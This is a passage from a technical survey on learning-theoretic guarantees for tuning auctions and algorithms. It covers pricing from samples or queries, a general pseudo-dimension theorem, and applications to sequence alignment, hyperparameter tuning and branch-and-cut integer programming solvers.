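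In the construction, there are 2^(m/100) possible buyers, each with a random set of items that she values highly. Her value for these items is 2ˣ with probability 2⁻ˣ, so the average value is about log₂H, but no single price earns more than about 2. A seller who knew all the sets could offer each buyer a lottery over her own set at close to her value, and nobody else would want it because the sets overlap so little, but a short description cannot encode so many sets.

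The result concerns growth as the number of items m increases, rather than sellers with a few dozen items. The quantity 2^(m/400) is only 2 at 400 items and reaches 33 million at 10,000. The fraction 1/log H is also easy to achieve. The seller can try the prices 1, 2, 4 and so on up to H, charging the same price for every item, and keep the one that does best on her records. The number of records she needs is polynomial in H.

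*Multi-Item Mechanisms without Item-Independence* (2019) proposes learning auctions for values whose joint distribution has some known structure, of the kind statisticians use to describe high-dimensional data compactly. This assumption lies between independence and arbitrary correlation.

### One distribution and a growing sample

In the guarantees above, the hardest distribution may change with N. Suppose a buyer's value has one of two distributions. In the first, it is always 1. In the second, it is N³ with probability 1/N² and 1 otherwise. With N records, the seller will probably see only ones under either distribution, so she cannot tell whether to charge 1 or N³. But if the distribution stays the same while she collects more records, the rare value eventually appears.

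In *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization*, Hanneke, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026) study how fast the expected loss falls in this setting for one item and one buyer. Their rates do not cover distributions with infinite optimal revenue.

| Distribution | How fast the loss can fall |
|---|---|
| No finite price achieves the optimal revenue | arbitrarily slowly |
| Some price achieves it | almost like 1/√N |
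| Bounded values | faster than 1/√N |
| Some price achieves it, and the possible values are isolated points without a limit point, such as whole numbers | almost exponentially |
| Finitely many possible values | exponentially |

Even in the worst row, the loss goes to zero for a seller who picks the best price on her records among those up to log N. Without such a limit, the loss may not go to zero. Hanneke and colleagues consider a buyer whose value is 4ᵏ with probability C/4ᵏ for each k = 1, 2, 3, …, and 1 otherwise. With C = 3/8, a price of 1 always earns 1, and a price of 4ᵏ earns ½ on average. However large k is, N = 4ᵏ records have about a 5 per cent chance of including at least two equal to 4ᵏ. When they do, the price 4ᵏ earns at least 2 on average on the records, so the seller picks a price above 1 and earns only ½ on average in the next sale.

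Their remedy is to choose a higher price only if it beats every lower price on the records by a margin that shrinks as N grows. The loss then falls almost exponentially. For bounded values, the plain empirical optimum already achieves the best possible rate.

The constants in these rates depend on the unknown distribution, so a seller cannot use them to work out how many records she needs. For the buyer who values the item at N³ with probability 1/N², the loss falls exponentially only after about N² records, because the rare value takes about that many to appear. Hanneke and colleagues leave open the case of several bidders and the exact rates for regular and MHR distributions.

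### Records of sales instead of values

A shop usually knows only whether a customer bought at the posted price. Theorists call this observation a price query, and a record of the customer's full value a sample. Queries alone can never guarantee a fraction 1 − ε of the optimal revenue. Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026) explain in *Pricing Query Complexity of Multiplicative Revenue Approximation* that the seller doesn't know whether to start testing at a cent or at a million dollars. For example, if a buyer's value is exponentially distributed with an unknown mean, no fixed number of queries is enough for every mean.

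For well-behaved distributions, Tang and colleagues solve this problem with a single sample, which they use to fix a range of prices to search. If the seller instead knows that values lie between 1 and H, she needs about H/ε³ queries for arbitrary distributions, compared with H/ε² samples.

In *Query-Sample Tradeoffs for Revenue Maximization*, Jin, Tang and colleagues (2026) work out how far queries can replace samples when there is one buyer. They cover regular and MHR distributions and a wider version of each, called quasi-regular and quasi-MHR. The table omits constants and a common factor of ln(1/δ).

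| Distribution | Samples only | Queries after one sample |
|---|---|---|
| MHR | 1/ε^(3/2) | 1/ε² |
| Quasi-MHR | 1/ε² | 1/ε³ |
| Regular | 1/ε³ | 1/ε³ |
| Quasi-regular | 1/ε³ | (1/ε³)·ln(1/ε) |

The sample bounds for MHR and regular distributions improve on those in *Making the Most of Your Samples* (2014) and related work by removing a factor of ln(1/ε).

Only quasi-MHR distributions let the seller gradually replace samples with queries. For any c between 0 and 1, 1/ε^(2−c) samples and 1/ε^(2+c) queries are enough. With ε = 0.01, she could use 10,000 samples, or 1,000 samples and 100,000 queries, or 100 samples and a million queries. For MHR and regular distributions, a seller with a small constant fraction of the samples in the table needs as many queries, up to constant factors, as a seller with one sample. She should therefore collect either one sample or nearly all of them.

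Learning with several items takes more queries. If each query tests the price of one item, Teng and Wang need about m²/ε³ queries for the unit-demand buyer, compared with m/ε² samples.

### Choosing an approach

The table compares the approaches for a seller who has samples.

| Approach | Assumptions | Target | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform convergence for a family | revenue at most U | best auction in the family | search over the family, often hard |
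| Splitting by item | additive bidders, independent items | best item prices or reserves | separate search for each item |
| Guo and colleagues | one item, independent bidders | best auction of all | almost linear in the number of records |
| Cai and Daskalakis | independent bidders and items | constant fraction of the best auction | polynomial in the cases listed above |
| Gonczarowski and Weinberg | independent bidders and items, bounded values | within ε of the best nearly truthful auction | no efficient method known |

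Independence is a strong assumption, since wealthier bidders may value everything more highly. A seller can look for correlations in her records, but finding none does not prove independence. Each guarantee in the last four rows depends on independence between items, between bidders or both. The guarantee in the first row requires neither, and it also covers auctions found by trial and error.

On the other hand, a guarantee relative to the best auction in a family is of little use if even that auction earns little. For one item, Guo and colleagues' auction requires no choice of family and takes little computation, so a seller with independent bidders has little reason to search a family. For many items the decision is harder. A guaranteed constant fraction of the optimum can be small, such as Morgenstern and Roughgarden's sixth for one additive buyer, and an auction from a well-chosen family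 may earn much more. For one unit-demand buyer with independent values, Teng and Wang cite a proof that the best item prices earn at least a third of the optimum. Prices fitted to about m/ε² records are nearly the best item prices, so the seller gets both kinds of guarantee from the same search.

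## The general theorem for procedures other than auctions

The counting argument for auctions works because revenue on one instance has a simple form inside each region of the parameter space, and there are not too many regions. Many other procedures have the same structure. In 2019, Balcan and colleagues proved a single theorem that covers them, including rules for collective decisions and programs that align DNA. The theorem also allows curved boundaries between regions and nonlinear performance inside them.

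### Boundary functions and piece functions

The theorem involves two classes of functions on the parameter space. The class G contains *boundary functions*, which give an answer of 0 or 1 for each parameter vector p, depending for example on which side of a hyperplane p lies. The class F contains *piece functions*, which give a number for each p, such as constants or linear functions. The theorem applies if there is a number k such that every instance has

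- k boundary functions from G, and
- a piece function from F for each combination of their k answers,

and performance at p equals the value at p of the piece function that goes with the answers at p. For a posted price and a buyer with value $4, one boundary function is enough. It checks whether the price is at most $4. If it is, the piece function is the price itself, and otherwise it is zero.

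The bound depends on the *dual classes* G* and F*, in which parameters and functions swap roles. In G*, each p becomes a function that takes a boundary function g as its input and returns g(p). F* works the same way. If G* has VC dimension V and F* has pseudo-dimension P, the family's pseudo-dimension is

O( (P + V)·log(P + V) + V·log k ).

For hyperplanes and linear pieces in d dimensions, V and P are both d, and the bound becomes O(d log(dk)), the same as for delineable auctions. If the pieces are constants, P is 0, because a constant takes the same value at every p and so F* contains only one function.

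### The proof

A family that shatters N instances with targets z₁, …, z_N must produce all 2ᴺ patterns of values above and below the targets. The N instances together have at most kN boundary functions. We can divide the parameter vectors into regions according to the answers these functions give, and within a region each instance uses a single piece function.

To count the regions, we count the different lists of kN answers that can occur as p varies. Sauer's lemma limits the number of ways to label a fixed set of points as the classifier varies. Here the kN boundary functions are fixed and the point p varies, so we apply the lemma to G*, where the boundary functions are the points and each p is a classifier. This gives at most (ekN)ⱽ regions.

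Inside one region, let fᵢ be the piece function of instance i. The pattern at p depends on whether fᵢ(p) reaches zᵢ for each i. Again the functions are fixed and p varies, so the lemma applied to F* allows at most (eN)ᴾ patterns per region. Hence

2ᴺ ≤ (ekN)ⱽ · (eN)ᴾ,

and solving for N, as in the proof for delineable families, gives the theorem.

Ties need less care than for delineable families because every boundary function is defined at every p, including points on the boundary. If a procedure behaves differently exactly at a tie, two boundary functions can describe the same hyperplane, one testing "at most" and the other "at least".

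The theorem would be false if it used the VC dimension of G instead of G*. Suppose the parameter p is a whole number from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1, and performance on instance j is the j-th of the 64 binary digits of p. Each instance has one boundary function, the digit, and the pieces are the constants 0 and 1. The family shatters all 64 instances, since every pattern of digits belongs to some p. But G contains only 64 functions, and shattering seven values of p would take 128, so its VC dimension is at most 6. With V = 6, Sauer's lemma would limit the number of patterns to about 600 million, but 2⁶⁴ occur. The VC dimension of G* is 64, which allows all of them.

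The difference matters little for hyperplanes. Half-spaces in d dimensions have VC dimension d + 1, and their dual class has VC dimension d, because more than d hyperplanes cannot divide the space into all the regions that shattering requires.

### Sequence alignment

To align two DNA or protein sequences, we write one above the other and insert gap characters so that related letters line up. For example, we can align GATCC and AGCC by writing GATCC above AG–CC, or –GATCC above AG––CC.

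A standard program gives each alignment the score

matches − p₁·(mismatches) − p₂·(inserted gap characters) − p₃·(gaps),

where a gap is an unbroken run of gap characters. It finds the alignment with the highest score by dynamic programming, which builds the best alignment of two strings from the best alignments of their shorter beginnings. Molecular biologists disagree about the right penalties, so a user may want to tune them on pairs of strings for which laboratory work has established a reference alignment. Performance is the share of the letter pairs in the reference that the program's alignment also contains.

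Suppose the second alignment above is the reference. It pairs G with G and both Cs with Cs. The first alignment contains only the two pairs of Cs, so its performance is 2/3. Its score is 2 − 2p₁ − p₂ − p₃, and the reference's score is 3 − 3p₂ − 2p₃. The two tie on the plane

2p₂ + p₃ = 1 + 2p₁.

If the program is choosing between these two alignments, its performance jumps from 2/3 to 1 as the penalties cross this plane. Every pair of alignments has such a plane, and the program's output does not change between the planes. Performance is therefore piecewise constant, and V is at most 3 plus a constant.

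The number of planes seems enormous. Balcan and colleagues bound the number of alignments of two strings of length n by 2ⁿ·n²ⁿ⁺¹, which gives up to 4ⁿ·n⁴ⁿ⁺² planes. But the score depends only on the numbers of matches, mismatches, gap characters and gaps. Alignments with the same counts tie at every setting, so the penalties cannot choose between them. For strings of 1,000 letters, this leaves about two billion combinations of counts and about 2 × 10¹⁸ planes. Doubling the planes to allow for ties, as in the proof for delineable families, shattering N pairs of strings requires

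2ᴺ ≤ (4 × 10¹⁸·N + 1)³,

which holds only up to N = 208. With a plane for every pair of alignments, the limit would be about 126,000. Earlier researchers had shown that only about n^(3/2) alignments can ever be optimal as the penalties vary, and Balcan and colleagues use this to obtain a pseudo-dimension of O(log n).

The matching lower bound, mentioned earlier, needs only one parameter. Balcan and colleagues set the penalties for mismatches and gaps to zero and vary only p, the penalty for each gap character. They build strings from blocks. Block j consists of j letters aⱼ followed by bⱼdⱼ in the first string, and bⱼ followed by j letters cⱼ and dⱼ in the second. With three blocks, the strings are

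a₁b₁d₁ a₂a₂b₂d₂ a₃a₃a₃b₃d₃

b₁c₁d₁ b₂c₂c₂d₂ b₃c₃c₃c₃d₃.

Without gaps, the dⱼ line up but the bⱼ do not. Lining up the two copies of bⱼ takes 2j gap characters and gains one match, so it raises the score only if p is below 1/(2j). As p falls, the program lines up b₁, then b₂, then b₃. The reference alignment also lines up the two copies of b₂, but it pairs b₁ and b₃ in the second string with the first a₁ and the first a₃ in the first string. Each new match therefore lowers performance if j is odd and raises it if j is even.

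A second pair of strings consists of block 2 alone, and its reference lines up b₂ and d₂. The table uses a target of 3/4 for both pairs.

| Penalty p | First pair of strings | Second pair of strings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4/6, below | 1, above |
| 0.2 | 5/6, above | 1, above |
| 0.3 | 4/6, below | 1/2, below |
| 0.6 | 5/6, above | 1/2, below |

All four patterns occur. With more blocks, the performance on the first pair alternates at every threshold, on the second at every second threshold, on the third at every fourth, and so on, like the digits of a binary counter. Shattering five pairs takes 31 blocks, or strings of 558 letters, and shattering ten takes 1,023 blocks, or about half a million letters. The length n grows with the square of the number of blocks, so the pseudo-dimension is at least about half of log₂ n. For strings of 1,000 letters, it is between 5 and 208.

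A user who trusts some default program can add it to the family, even if it works in a completely different way from the other members. This adds at most one pattern, so the bound hardly changes, and the best member of the larger family is at least as good as the default.

### Several alignments in a row, RNA and voting

To align κ strings, programs commonly merge them two at a time along a tree. After each merge, the program replaces the two strings with one consensus string, so the input to later merges depends on the penalties. Balcan and colleagues' bound for this procedure is roughly proportional to n and contains a factor of d for every level of the tree.

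Counting one merge at a time gives a much smaller bound. In a region where all earlier merges have fixed results on all N instances, the next merge aligns fixed strings, so each instance adds at most t planes. Together these planes cut the region into at most (2Nt + 1)³ parts. After κ − 1 merges there are at most (2Nt + 1)^(3(κ−1)) regions. Since t is polynomial in nκ, the pseudo-dimension is O(κ log(nκ)). The same reasoning works for any procedure that solves several optimisation problems in a row, because the numbers of parts multiply and their logarithms add.

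RNA molecules fold because some of their letters bind to each other. One program predicts the folding by maximising p times the number of bound pairs plus (1 − p) times a score for stable neighbouring pairs. Among foldings with the same number of pairs, the one with the best stability score scores highest overall at every p below 1. A strand of n letters has at most n/2 pairs, so at most n/2 + 1 foldings need to be considered. The program's output therefore changes only O(n) times as p varies, and the pseudo-dimension is O(log n).

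In the alignment example k had to be large, but the voting example of Balcan and colleagues has few boundaries and a large V. A group of n agents chooses between m alternatives by maximising a weighted sum of the agents' values, and the designer sets the weights to make the total unweighted value as high as possible. At least one agent must have weight zero, and the zero-weight agents receive the payments that keep the others truthful. Each pair of alternatives gives one hyperplane, so the pseudo-dimension is O(n log m). For the lower bound, take two alternatives and n/2 instances. In instance j, agent j values the first alternative at 1, agent n/2 + j values the second at 0.1, and all other values are 0. For each j, the designer gives one of these two agents weight 1 and the other weight 0, which makes the total value either 1 or 0.1. The family therefore shatters all n/2 instances although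 each has only one hyperplane, so a bound that depended only on k would be false.

### Polynomial boundaries

To apply the theorem, we have to bound the VC dimension of G* and the pseudo-dimension of F*, which can be difficult for curved boundaries. In 1993, Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum found another method, which counts the steps a computer needs to check whether performance at p reaches a target z, if it can only add, subtract, multiply, divide and branch on whether a number is at least zero. Peter Bartlett, Piotr Indyk and Tal Wagner refined the method in 2022 by replacing the number of steps with the number Λ of distinct expressions whose sign the computer may check, and the highest degree Δ of any expression in the parameters.

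Ridge regression is a simple example. It fits a coefficient θ to training data, with a penalty pθ² to keep θ small. With a single training observation b, it minimises (θ − b)² + pθ², so θ = b/(1 + p). If b′ is a separate validation observation, the loss is (b′ − b/(1 + p))². To test whether the loss reaches z, the computer adds 1 to p, divides b by the result, subtracts this from b′, squares the difference and subtracts z. It then checks the sign of this one expression, which has degree 2.

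N instances give at most NΛ expressions. By a 1968 theorem of Hugh Warren, the signs of NΛ polynomials of degree Δ in d parameters can form at most (4eNΛΔ/d)ᵈ patterns, ties aside, when NΛ is at least d. Shattering the N instances requires 2ᴺ to be at most about this number, so the pseudo-dimension is O(d log(ΔΛ)). Hyperplanes are the case Δ = 1, and raising the degree changes only the logarithm.

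Allowing polynomials also improves the earlier bound for affine maximiser auctions (AMAs). AMA payments divide by the bidders' weights, so the earlier count used about n(n+1)ᵐ coordinates to make revenue linear. With polynomials, we can keep the original parameters. The comparisons between allocations are linear in the weights and boosts, and they cut the space into regions as before. Inside a region, multiplying revenue minus the target by all n weights gives a polynomial of degree n, and Warren's theorem limits the number of patterns. The bound falls from O(nm(n+1)ᵐ log n) to O(m(n+1)ᵐ log n), the same order as for λ-auctions. For five bidders and ten items, the limit falls from about 38 billion to about six billion.

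The method also covers procedures that contain an optimisation problem without a simple formula for its solution. Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Provable Data-driven Projection Method for Quadratic Programming*, study how to speed up large optimisation problems by searching only among combinations of a few chosen directions, which are the parameters. In a linear program, the best solution lies at a corner of the feasible set, so the check can go through all the corners, whose coordinates are ratios of polynomials in the parameters. In a quadratic program, the best solution may lie anywhere in the feasible set, so they instead go through the sets of constraints that might hold with equality and solve a system of linear equations for each. They first change the objective slightly so that each system has a single solution. Going through every set is not a practical way to solve the problem, but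 it shows that the check needs only a limited number of expressions, whichever solver the user runs.

The theorem also applies to iterative procedures. In *Generalization Guarantees on Data-Driven Tuning of Gradient Descent with Langevin Updates*, Goyal, Rongali and colleagues (2026) tune the step size and the regulariser of a training method that adds random noise to every step. Each step can multiply the number of cases and the degree of the expressions, so the logarithm in the bound grows with the number of steps. The number of steps is typically proportional to the number of model weights r, so with d tuned parameters the pseudo-dimension is O(dr), up to logarithmic factors.

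### Exponentials and logarithms

Some procedures have a parameter in an exponent, such as a program that predicts which stretches of a genome fold into compact regions. The score of a set of stretches can be rewritten as a sum of terms c/Lᵖ, where L is the length of a stretch and c depends only on the data. Since p is the only parameter, it is enough to count the values of p at which two sets tie. Two sets tie when a sum of at most n such terms equals zero, which happens at fewer than n values of p unless they tie at every p.

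A set of non-overlapping stretches is determined by its endpoints, so a genome of length n has at most 2ⁿ such sets. The output therefore changes at fewer than n·4ⁿ values of p, and the pseudo-dimension is O(n). Balcan and colleagues give a bound of O(n²), because they allow for 2^(n²) possible sets.

With several parameters, curved boundaries can meet in complicated ways. *Algorithm Configuration for Structured Pfaffian Settings* (Balcan, Nguyen and Sharma, 2024) extends Goldberg and Jerrum's method to *Pfaffian functions*, which Askold Khovanskii introduced. A Pfaffian function is a polynomial in the variables and the functions in a *Pfaffian chain*. This chain is a list of functions in which each function's derivatives are polynomials in the variables, the function itself and the functions before it. For example, eˣ forms a chain by itself because it is its own derivative, so e²ˣ + x³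 is a Pfaffian function.

A family of clustering procedures that repeatedly merge the two closest clusters needs a longer chain. Their parameters include weights β₁ and β₂ on two measures of distance and an exponent α, and the comparisons involve terms such as Dᵅ, where D = β₁d₁ + β₂d₂. The chain 1/D, ln D, Dᵅ works. The derivative of Dᵅ is ln D · Dᵅ with respect to α and α·d₁·(1/D)·Dᵅ with respect to β₁.

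If the check for each instance and target uses a chain of at most q functions, the pseudo-dimension is at most d²q² plus terms that depend only logarithmically on the degrees and the number of expressions. The square comes from Khovanskii's limit on the number of parts into which Pfaffian functions can cut the space. For polynomials q is 0, so the d²q² term disappears. Balcan and colleagues point out that one procedure can have chains of different lengths, so a good bound depends on finding a short one. The theorem does not cover classifiers built from sin(θx), because Pfaffian functions have only finitely many separate zeros and the sine function on the whole line has infinitely many.

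### When the value is itself a minimum

In ridge regression with one coefficient, a formula gives the best θ. In general, performance may be the minimum of a function f(p, θ) over r inner variables θ, such as the weights of a model, with no formula for that minimum. Researchers then assume that f on each instance is piecewise polynomial in p and θ together, with at most M boundaries, T pieces and degree Δ. Until recently, general bounds covered only procedures with a single tuned parameter.

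Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Provably Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function*, gave the first ones for d parameters. They start from the fact that the minimum is at least z exactly when

f(p, θ) ≥ z for every θ.

Logicians have long known how to rewrite such a statement without θ. For example, θ² + pθ + 1 is at least 0 for every θ exactly when p² ≤ 4. The rewritten statement contains only polynomials in p, so Goldberg and Jerrum's method applies. The number of polynomials may be very large, but the bound depends on its logarithm, so the bound is proportional to r instead of exponential in r.

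Le and colleagues also proved a lower bound by storing information in the digits of the parameters. Suppose there are four inner variables and one parameter, a whole number p between 0 and 4,095. The function f contains large penalties unless the inner variables are the four digits of p in base 8, so minimising over them recovers the digits. Each digit has three bits, and each of 12 instances adds ½ to f if a particular one of these 12 bits is 1. With a target of ¼, choosing p therefore gives every pattern of values above and below the target on the 12 instances. The penalty that forces a variable to be a whole number from 0 to 7 has degree 16. In general, with degree Δ, d parameters and r inner variables, the construction works for about dr·log₂(Δ/2) instances.

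However, the upper bound had a term d²r·log Δ, which was larger by a factor of d, and no lower bound depended on M or T. Later that year, *Tight Bounds for Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) closed most of this gap.

| Result | Bound on the pseudo-dimension, up to constants |
|---|---|
| Upper, Le and colleagues | dr·log(M + T + r) + d²r·log Δ |
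| Lower, Le and colleagues | dr·log Δ |
| Upper, Nguyen and Nguyen | d·log T + dr·log(M + r) + dr·log Δ |
| Lower, Nguyen and Nguyen | d·log T |
| Lower, Nguyen and Nguyen | dr·log(1 + M/r) |

Nguyen and Nguyen improved the upper bound by using the fact that the counting argument works without a rewritten statement, as long as the original statement's truth does not change within any connected piece of the parameter space. A rewritten statement must also distinguish the pieces where the original is true from those where it is false, which can take more polynomials. For example, p² > 4 holds on two separate intervals, p < −2 and p > 2. If the original statement is true on only one of them, a rewritten version needs another polynomial, such as p itself, to tell them apart. Counting connected pieces instead takes far fewer polynomials and removes the extra factor of d. Nguyen and Nguyen also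 split the statement into T separate ones, one for each piece of f, so that log T is no longer multiplied by r.

Each term in the new upper bound has a lower bound of the same form, proved by a separate construction. The terms for T and Δ match. The terms for M differ when there are about as many boundaries as inner variables, because the upper bound is then of order dr·log r and the lower bound is of order dr. If M is at least r², the M terms agree up to a constant factor.

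These results apply when performance is measured by the minimum value of the objective itself. That measure would be useless for choosing the penalty p in ridge regression, because the training objective (θ − b)² + pθ² has the minimum b²p/(1 + p), which is smallest at p = 0 whatever the data. People therefore choose p by its loss on validation data. If the training target is b = 4 and the validation target is b′ = 3, the best penalty is p = 1/3, which gives θ = 3.

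The condition then becomes that, for every θ, either the validation loss is at least z or some other θ′ does better on the training objective. The second set of inner variables turns the factor of r into r². Nguyen and Nguyen prove a bound of order d·log(T₁T₂) + dr²·log(MΔ), where T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pieces of the two objectives and M now also includes T₁ and r. Their lower bounds still apply, since the two objectives may be the same, but these grow only linearly in r, so whether r² is necessary remains open.

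When the best θ has a formula, as in ridge regression, there is no need to eliminate θ. Le and colleagues show that the bound is then O(d log(MΔ)), where M and Δ describe the formula and the validation loss. This bound often does not depend on the number of inner variables. For the elastic net, which combines two penalties, it matches a known lower bound.

### Dual functions that are only close to simple ones

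Some dual functions have a huge number of pieces but look simple from a distance, such as a staircase of tiny steps around three levels. Whether we can use the bound for the simple function depends on what "close" means. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2020), in *Refined bounds for algorithm configuration*, prove that it is enough for the two functions to be close at every parameter setting. If the dual function of instance i differs from its simple substitute by at most γᵢ anywhere, the family's Rademacher complexity on the sample is at most

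(complexity of the substitutes) + (average of the γᵢ).

This holds because replacing a function by its substitute changes each term of the correlation with random signs by at most γᵢ, whatever the parameters.

If performance lies between 0 and 1 and every dual function is a step function of one parameter with at most j steps, the Rademacher complexity on N instances is at most √(2·ln(N(j − 1) + 1)/N). Suppose we can prove only that each dual function has at most 10¹⁰⁰ steps, but each is within 0.01 of a function with three steps. For 10,000 instances, the formula gives 0.22 with 10¹⁰⁰ steps and 0.045 with three. Adding 0.01 for the approximation error gives a bound of 0.055, a quarter of 0.22.

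Dual functions can be close to a simple function on average over the parameter settings and still form a family with high Rademacher complexity. Take three instances and choose eight settings between 0 and 1, one for each pattern of above and below ½ across the instances. Let performance be ½ everywhere, except within 0.0001 of the eight settings, where it is 1 or 0 as the pattern requires. Each dual function is exactly ½ on more than 99.8 per cent of the range, so its average distance from ½ is below 0.001. The constant ½ has Rademacher complexity 0, but this family shatters the three instances and has complexity ½. With narrower spikes, the same construction works for any number of instances. A seller or engineer who chooses the setting with the best average on the sample will choose one inside a spike.

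The formal proof by Balcan and colleagues uses cosine waves instead of spikes, on a very short range of parameters. Their definition of "close on average" adds up the distance between two functions over the range without dividing by its length, so any two functions with values between 0 and 1 count as close there. The spikes show that the warning also holds on a range of any length.

This matters when someone replaces a procedure with a smoother version to tune it. In the mixed bundling example, revenue in profile B drops from 6 to 4 when the boost passes 2. Any continuous function must differ from this revenue by at least 1 at some boost, however steep it is near the drop. So although the smoothed auctions from the earlier discussion of softmax can be close to the true ones at almost every boost, a bound for the smoothed family does not carry over to the true one. The small change that Nguyen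 and Nguyen make to quadratic programs avoids this problem, because it changes the optimal value by an arbitrarily small amount at every parameter setting.

Balcan and colleagues tested their method by tuning one parameter of CPLEX, a commercial solver for integer programs. The dual functions are step functions. Earlier theory allows the number of steps to be exponential in the size of the solver's search, but the researchers generally found at most 1,600. They use a dynamic programme to compute the closest step function with any given number of steps, then choose the number that gives the best bound. To guarantee an error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, they needed about 100,000 instances in one test, compared with 70 million under the earlier bound. In two other tests, they needed 500 and 250 times fewer instances than the earlier bound required.

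Approximation accounts for the smaller part of this gain. A bound that used the largest number of steps in the sample needed at most four times as many instances as the refined one. The refined bound also uses 6,000 further instances to estimate the average distance, and the allowance for error in that estimate adds 0.05 to the bound however many training instances there are. The earlier bound is therefore better above about 100 million training instances.

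## A second full case: tuning an integer programming solver

CPLEX, the solver in the last experiment, solves integer programs. An integer program is the problem of finding the best values of some variables under linear constraints, where some or all of the variables must be whole numbers. Airlines solve integer programs to plan schedules, and shipping companies solve them to plan routes. Choosing the allocation in a VCG auction is also an integer program, with a yes-or-no variable for each bid on a bundle. Solvers have over a hundred parameters, and their speed on a given kind of problem can depend heavily on the settings.

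### Branch-and-cut

Most solvers use branch-and-cut. Suppose a van can carry 100 kilograms and we want the most valuable load from seven items. The numbers come from an example in *Learning to Branch* (Balcan, Dick and colleagues, 2018).

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 40 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 20 | 60 |
| Weight | 40 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 30 |

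The solver first drops the requirement that items stay whole. The resulting problem, the *linear relaxation*, is easy to solve. Its solution takes items 2 and 7 and half of item 1, for a value of 140, so no load of whole items can be worth more than 140. The solver then *branches* on item 1, creating one subproblem with item 1 in the van and one without it. It solves the relaxation of each and continues with the open subproblem that has the highest bound.

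| Decisions so far | Item the relaxation splits | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 140 |
| 1 in | 2 | 136 |
| 1 out | 6 | 135 |
| 1 in, 2 in | 7 | 120 |
| 1 in, 2 out | 6 | 120 |
| 1 out, 6 in | 2 | 116 |
| 1 out, 6 out | 3 | 133.3 |
| 1 out, 6 out, 3 in | 2 | 118 |
| 1 out, 6 out, 3 out | none | 133 |

The last row is a real load, made up of items 2, 4, 5 and 7. All the other open subproblems have bounds of 120 or less, so the solver discards them and stops. The subproblems form a tree with nine nodes. The solver solves a linear program at each node, so the size of the tree measures the work.

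A *cutting plane*, or cut, is an extra constraint that every whole-number solution satisfies but the current fractional solution violates. To make one for the van, multiply the weight limit by 0.02, then add 0.2 times the constraint x₁ ≤ 1 and 0.4 times the constraint x₇ ≤ 1. The sum is

x₁ + x₂ + 0.6x₃ + 0.2x₄ + 0.2x₅ + 0.8x₆ + x₇ ≤ 2.6.

Rounding the coefficients down cannot increase the left side, so x₁ + x₂ + x₇ ≤ 2.6. The left side is now a whole number for any real load, so it is at most 2. This inequality is a *Chvátal–Gomory cut* with multipliers 0.02, 0.2 and 0.4. Items 1, 2 and 7 weigh 120 kilograms together, so no real load contains all three, but the relaxation's solution had x₁ + x₂ + x₇ = 2.5. With the cut, the first bound falls from 140 to 135 and the tree shrinks from nine nodes to five. However, each cut makes every later relaxation slower to solve.

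### One rule for every node

With a single constraint, the relaxation splits at most one item, so the solver has no choice of branching variable. With more constraints it usually has several candidates and picks the one with the highest score. A common method is to try each candidate and record how far the bound falls in each of the two subproblems. The *linear scoring rule* then computes

(1 − μ) · (larger fall) + μ · (smaller fall)

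for a weight μ between 0 and 1. If the falls are 10 and 1 for variable A and 5 and 4 for variable B, the scores are 10 − 9μ and 5 − μ, so the solver picks A when μ is below 0.625 and B when it is above. SCIP, an open-source solver, sets μ to 5/6 for every problem, because this value did best in a comparison of five.

The solver applies the same μ at every node. If a small change in μ makes it branch on B instead of A at the root, all the subproblems below change, along with their candidates and scores. Balcan and colleagues use a problem that Robert Jeroslow published in 1974 to show how much this can matter. The task is to set k variables, each to 0 or 1, so that 2(x₁ + … + xₖ) = k, where k is odd. No solution exists because the left side is even and k is odd, but branching alone takes at least 2^((k−1)/2) nodes to establish this.

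The construction combines a version with n − 3 variables and a version with three variables in one program. The solver only has to show that one of them has no solution, and it stays with whichever it starts with. Starting with the small version takes only a few nodes, while starting with the large one takes 2^((n−4)/2), or about 262,000 for 40 variables. The objective determines the value of μ at which the solver switches from starting with one version to starting with the other, and this value can be anywhere between 1/3 and 1/2.

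This rules out choosing μ from a grid fixed in advance. Suppose two programs are equally likely, and one has a small tree only when μ is below 0.42, while the other has a small tree only when μ is above 0.41. Any μ outside the interval between 0.41 and 0.42 then produces an exponentially large tree half the time, and a grid with steps of 0.05 has no point in that interval.

### How often the tree can change

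On a fixed program, tree size as a function of μ is a step function, since the solver builds a new tree only when some choice changes. To bound the pseudo-dimension, Balcan and colleagues count the steps level by level. Suppose the top i levels of the tree are the same for all μ in some interval. The next level has at most 2ⁱ nodes. At each of them, the scores of at most n variables are straight lines in μ, so the highest line changes at most n − 1 times. The interval therefore splits into at most 2ⁱ·n parts. Multiplying over all n levels gives at most

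2^(n(n−1)/2) · nⁿ

intervals. One complication is that the solver may discard a node because of a solution it found elsewhere in the tree. The proof therefore first analyses a solver that never does this. If its larger tree stays the same, so does the real one.

N programs can be shattered only if 2ᴺ is at most about N times the number of intervals, so the pseudo-dimension is O(n²). For 100 variables, it is at most about 5,600.

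The argument requires path-wise scores, which depend only on the path from the root to the node and so allow a smaller count. A path consists of the variables the solver has branched on, in order, and the value each took, so there are at most (2n)ⁱ paths of length i. On each path, every pair of variables has at most one value of μ at which their scores tie. Counting these ties over all paths gives O(n log n), and the limit for 100 variables falls to about 630.

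The linear rule depends only on the subproblem, so the order of the path doesn't matter either. Each variable is free, fixed at 0 or fixed at 1, so there are at most 3ⁿ subproblems. The pseudo-dimension is then O(n), with an upper bound of about 180 for 100 variables.

*Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Branch-and-Cut* (2021) applies path-wise structure to a general model of tree search. Its bounds depend on the depth of the tree instead of the number of nodes. In *Generalization Guarantees for Learning Branch-and-Cut Policies in Integer Programming*, Cheng and Basu (2025) describe this as an exponential improvement.

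Some popular scores are not path-wise. *Pseudo-cost branching* saves time by using earlier branchings anywhere in the tree to estimate the falls, so a node's score depends on the whole search so far. For such scores, Balcan and colleagues need a cap U on the number of nodes, after which the solver gives up. With at most n choices at each of U nodes, there are at most nᵁ trees, and for d weighted scores the pseudo-dimension is O(dU log n + d log d). With 100 variables, a cap of 10,000 nodes and one weight, the bound on the pseudo-dimension is about 133,000.

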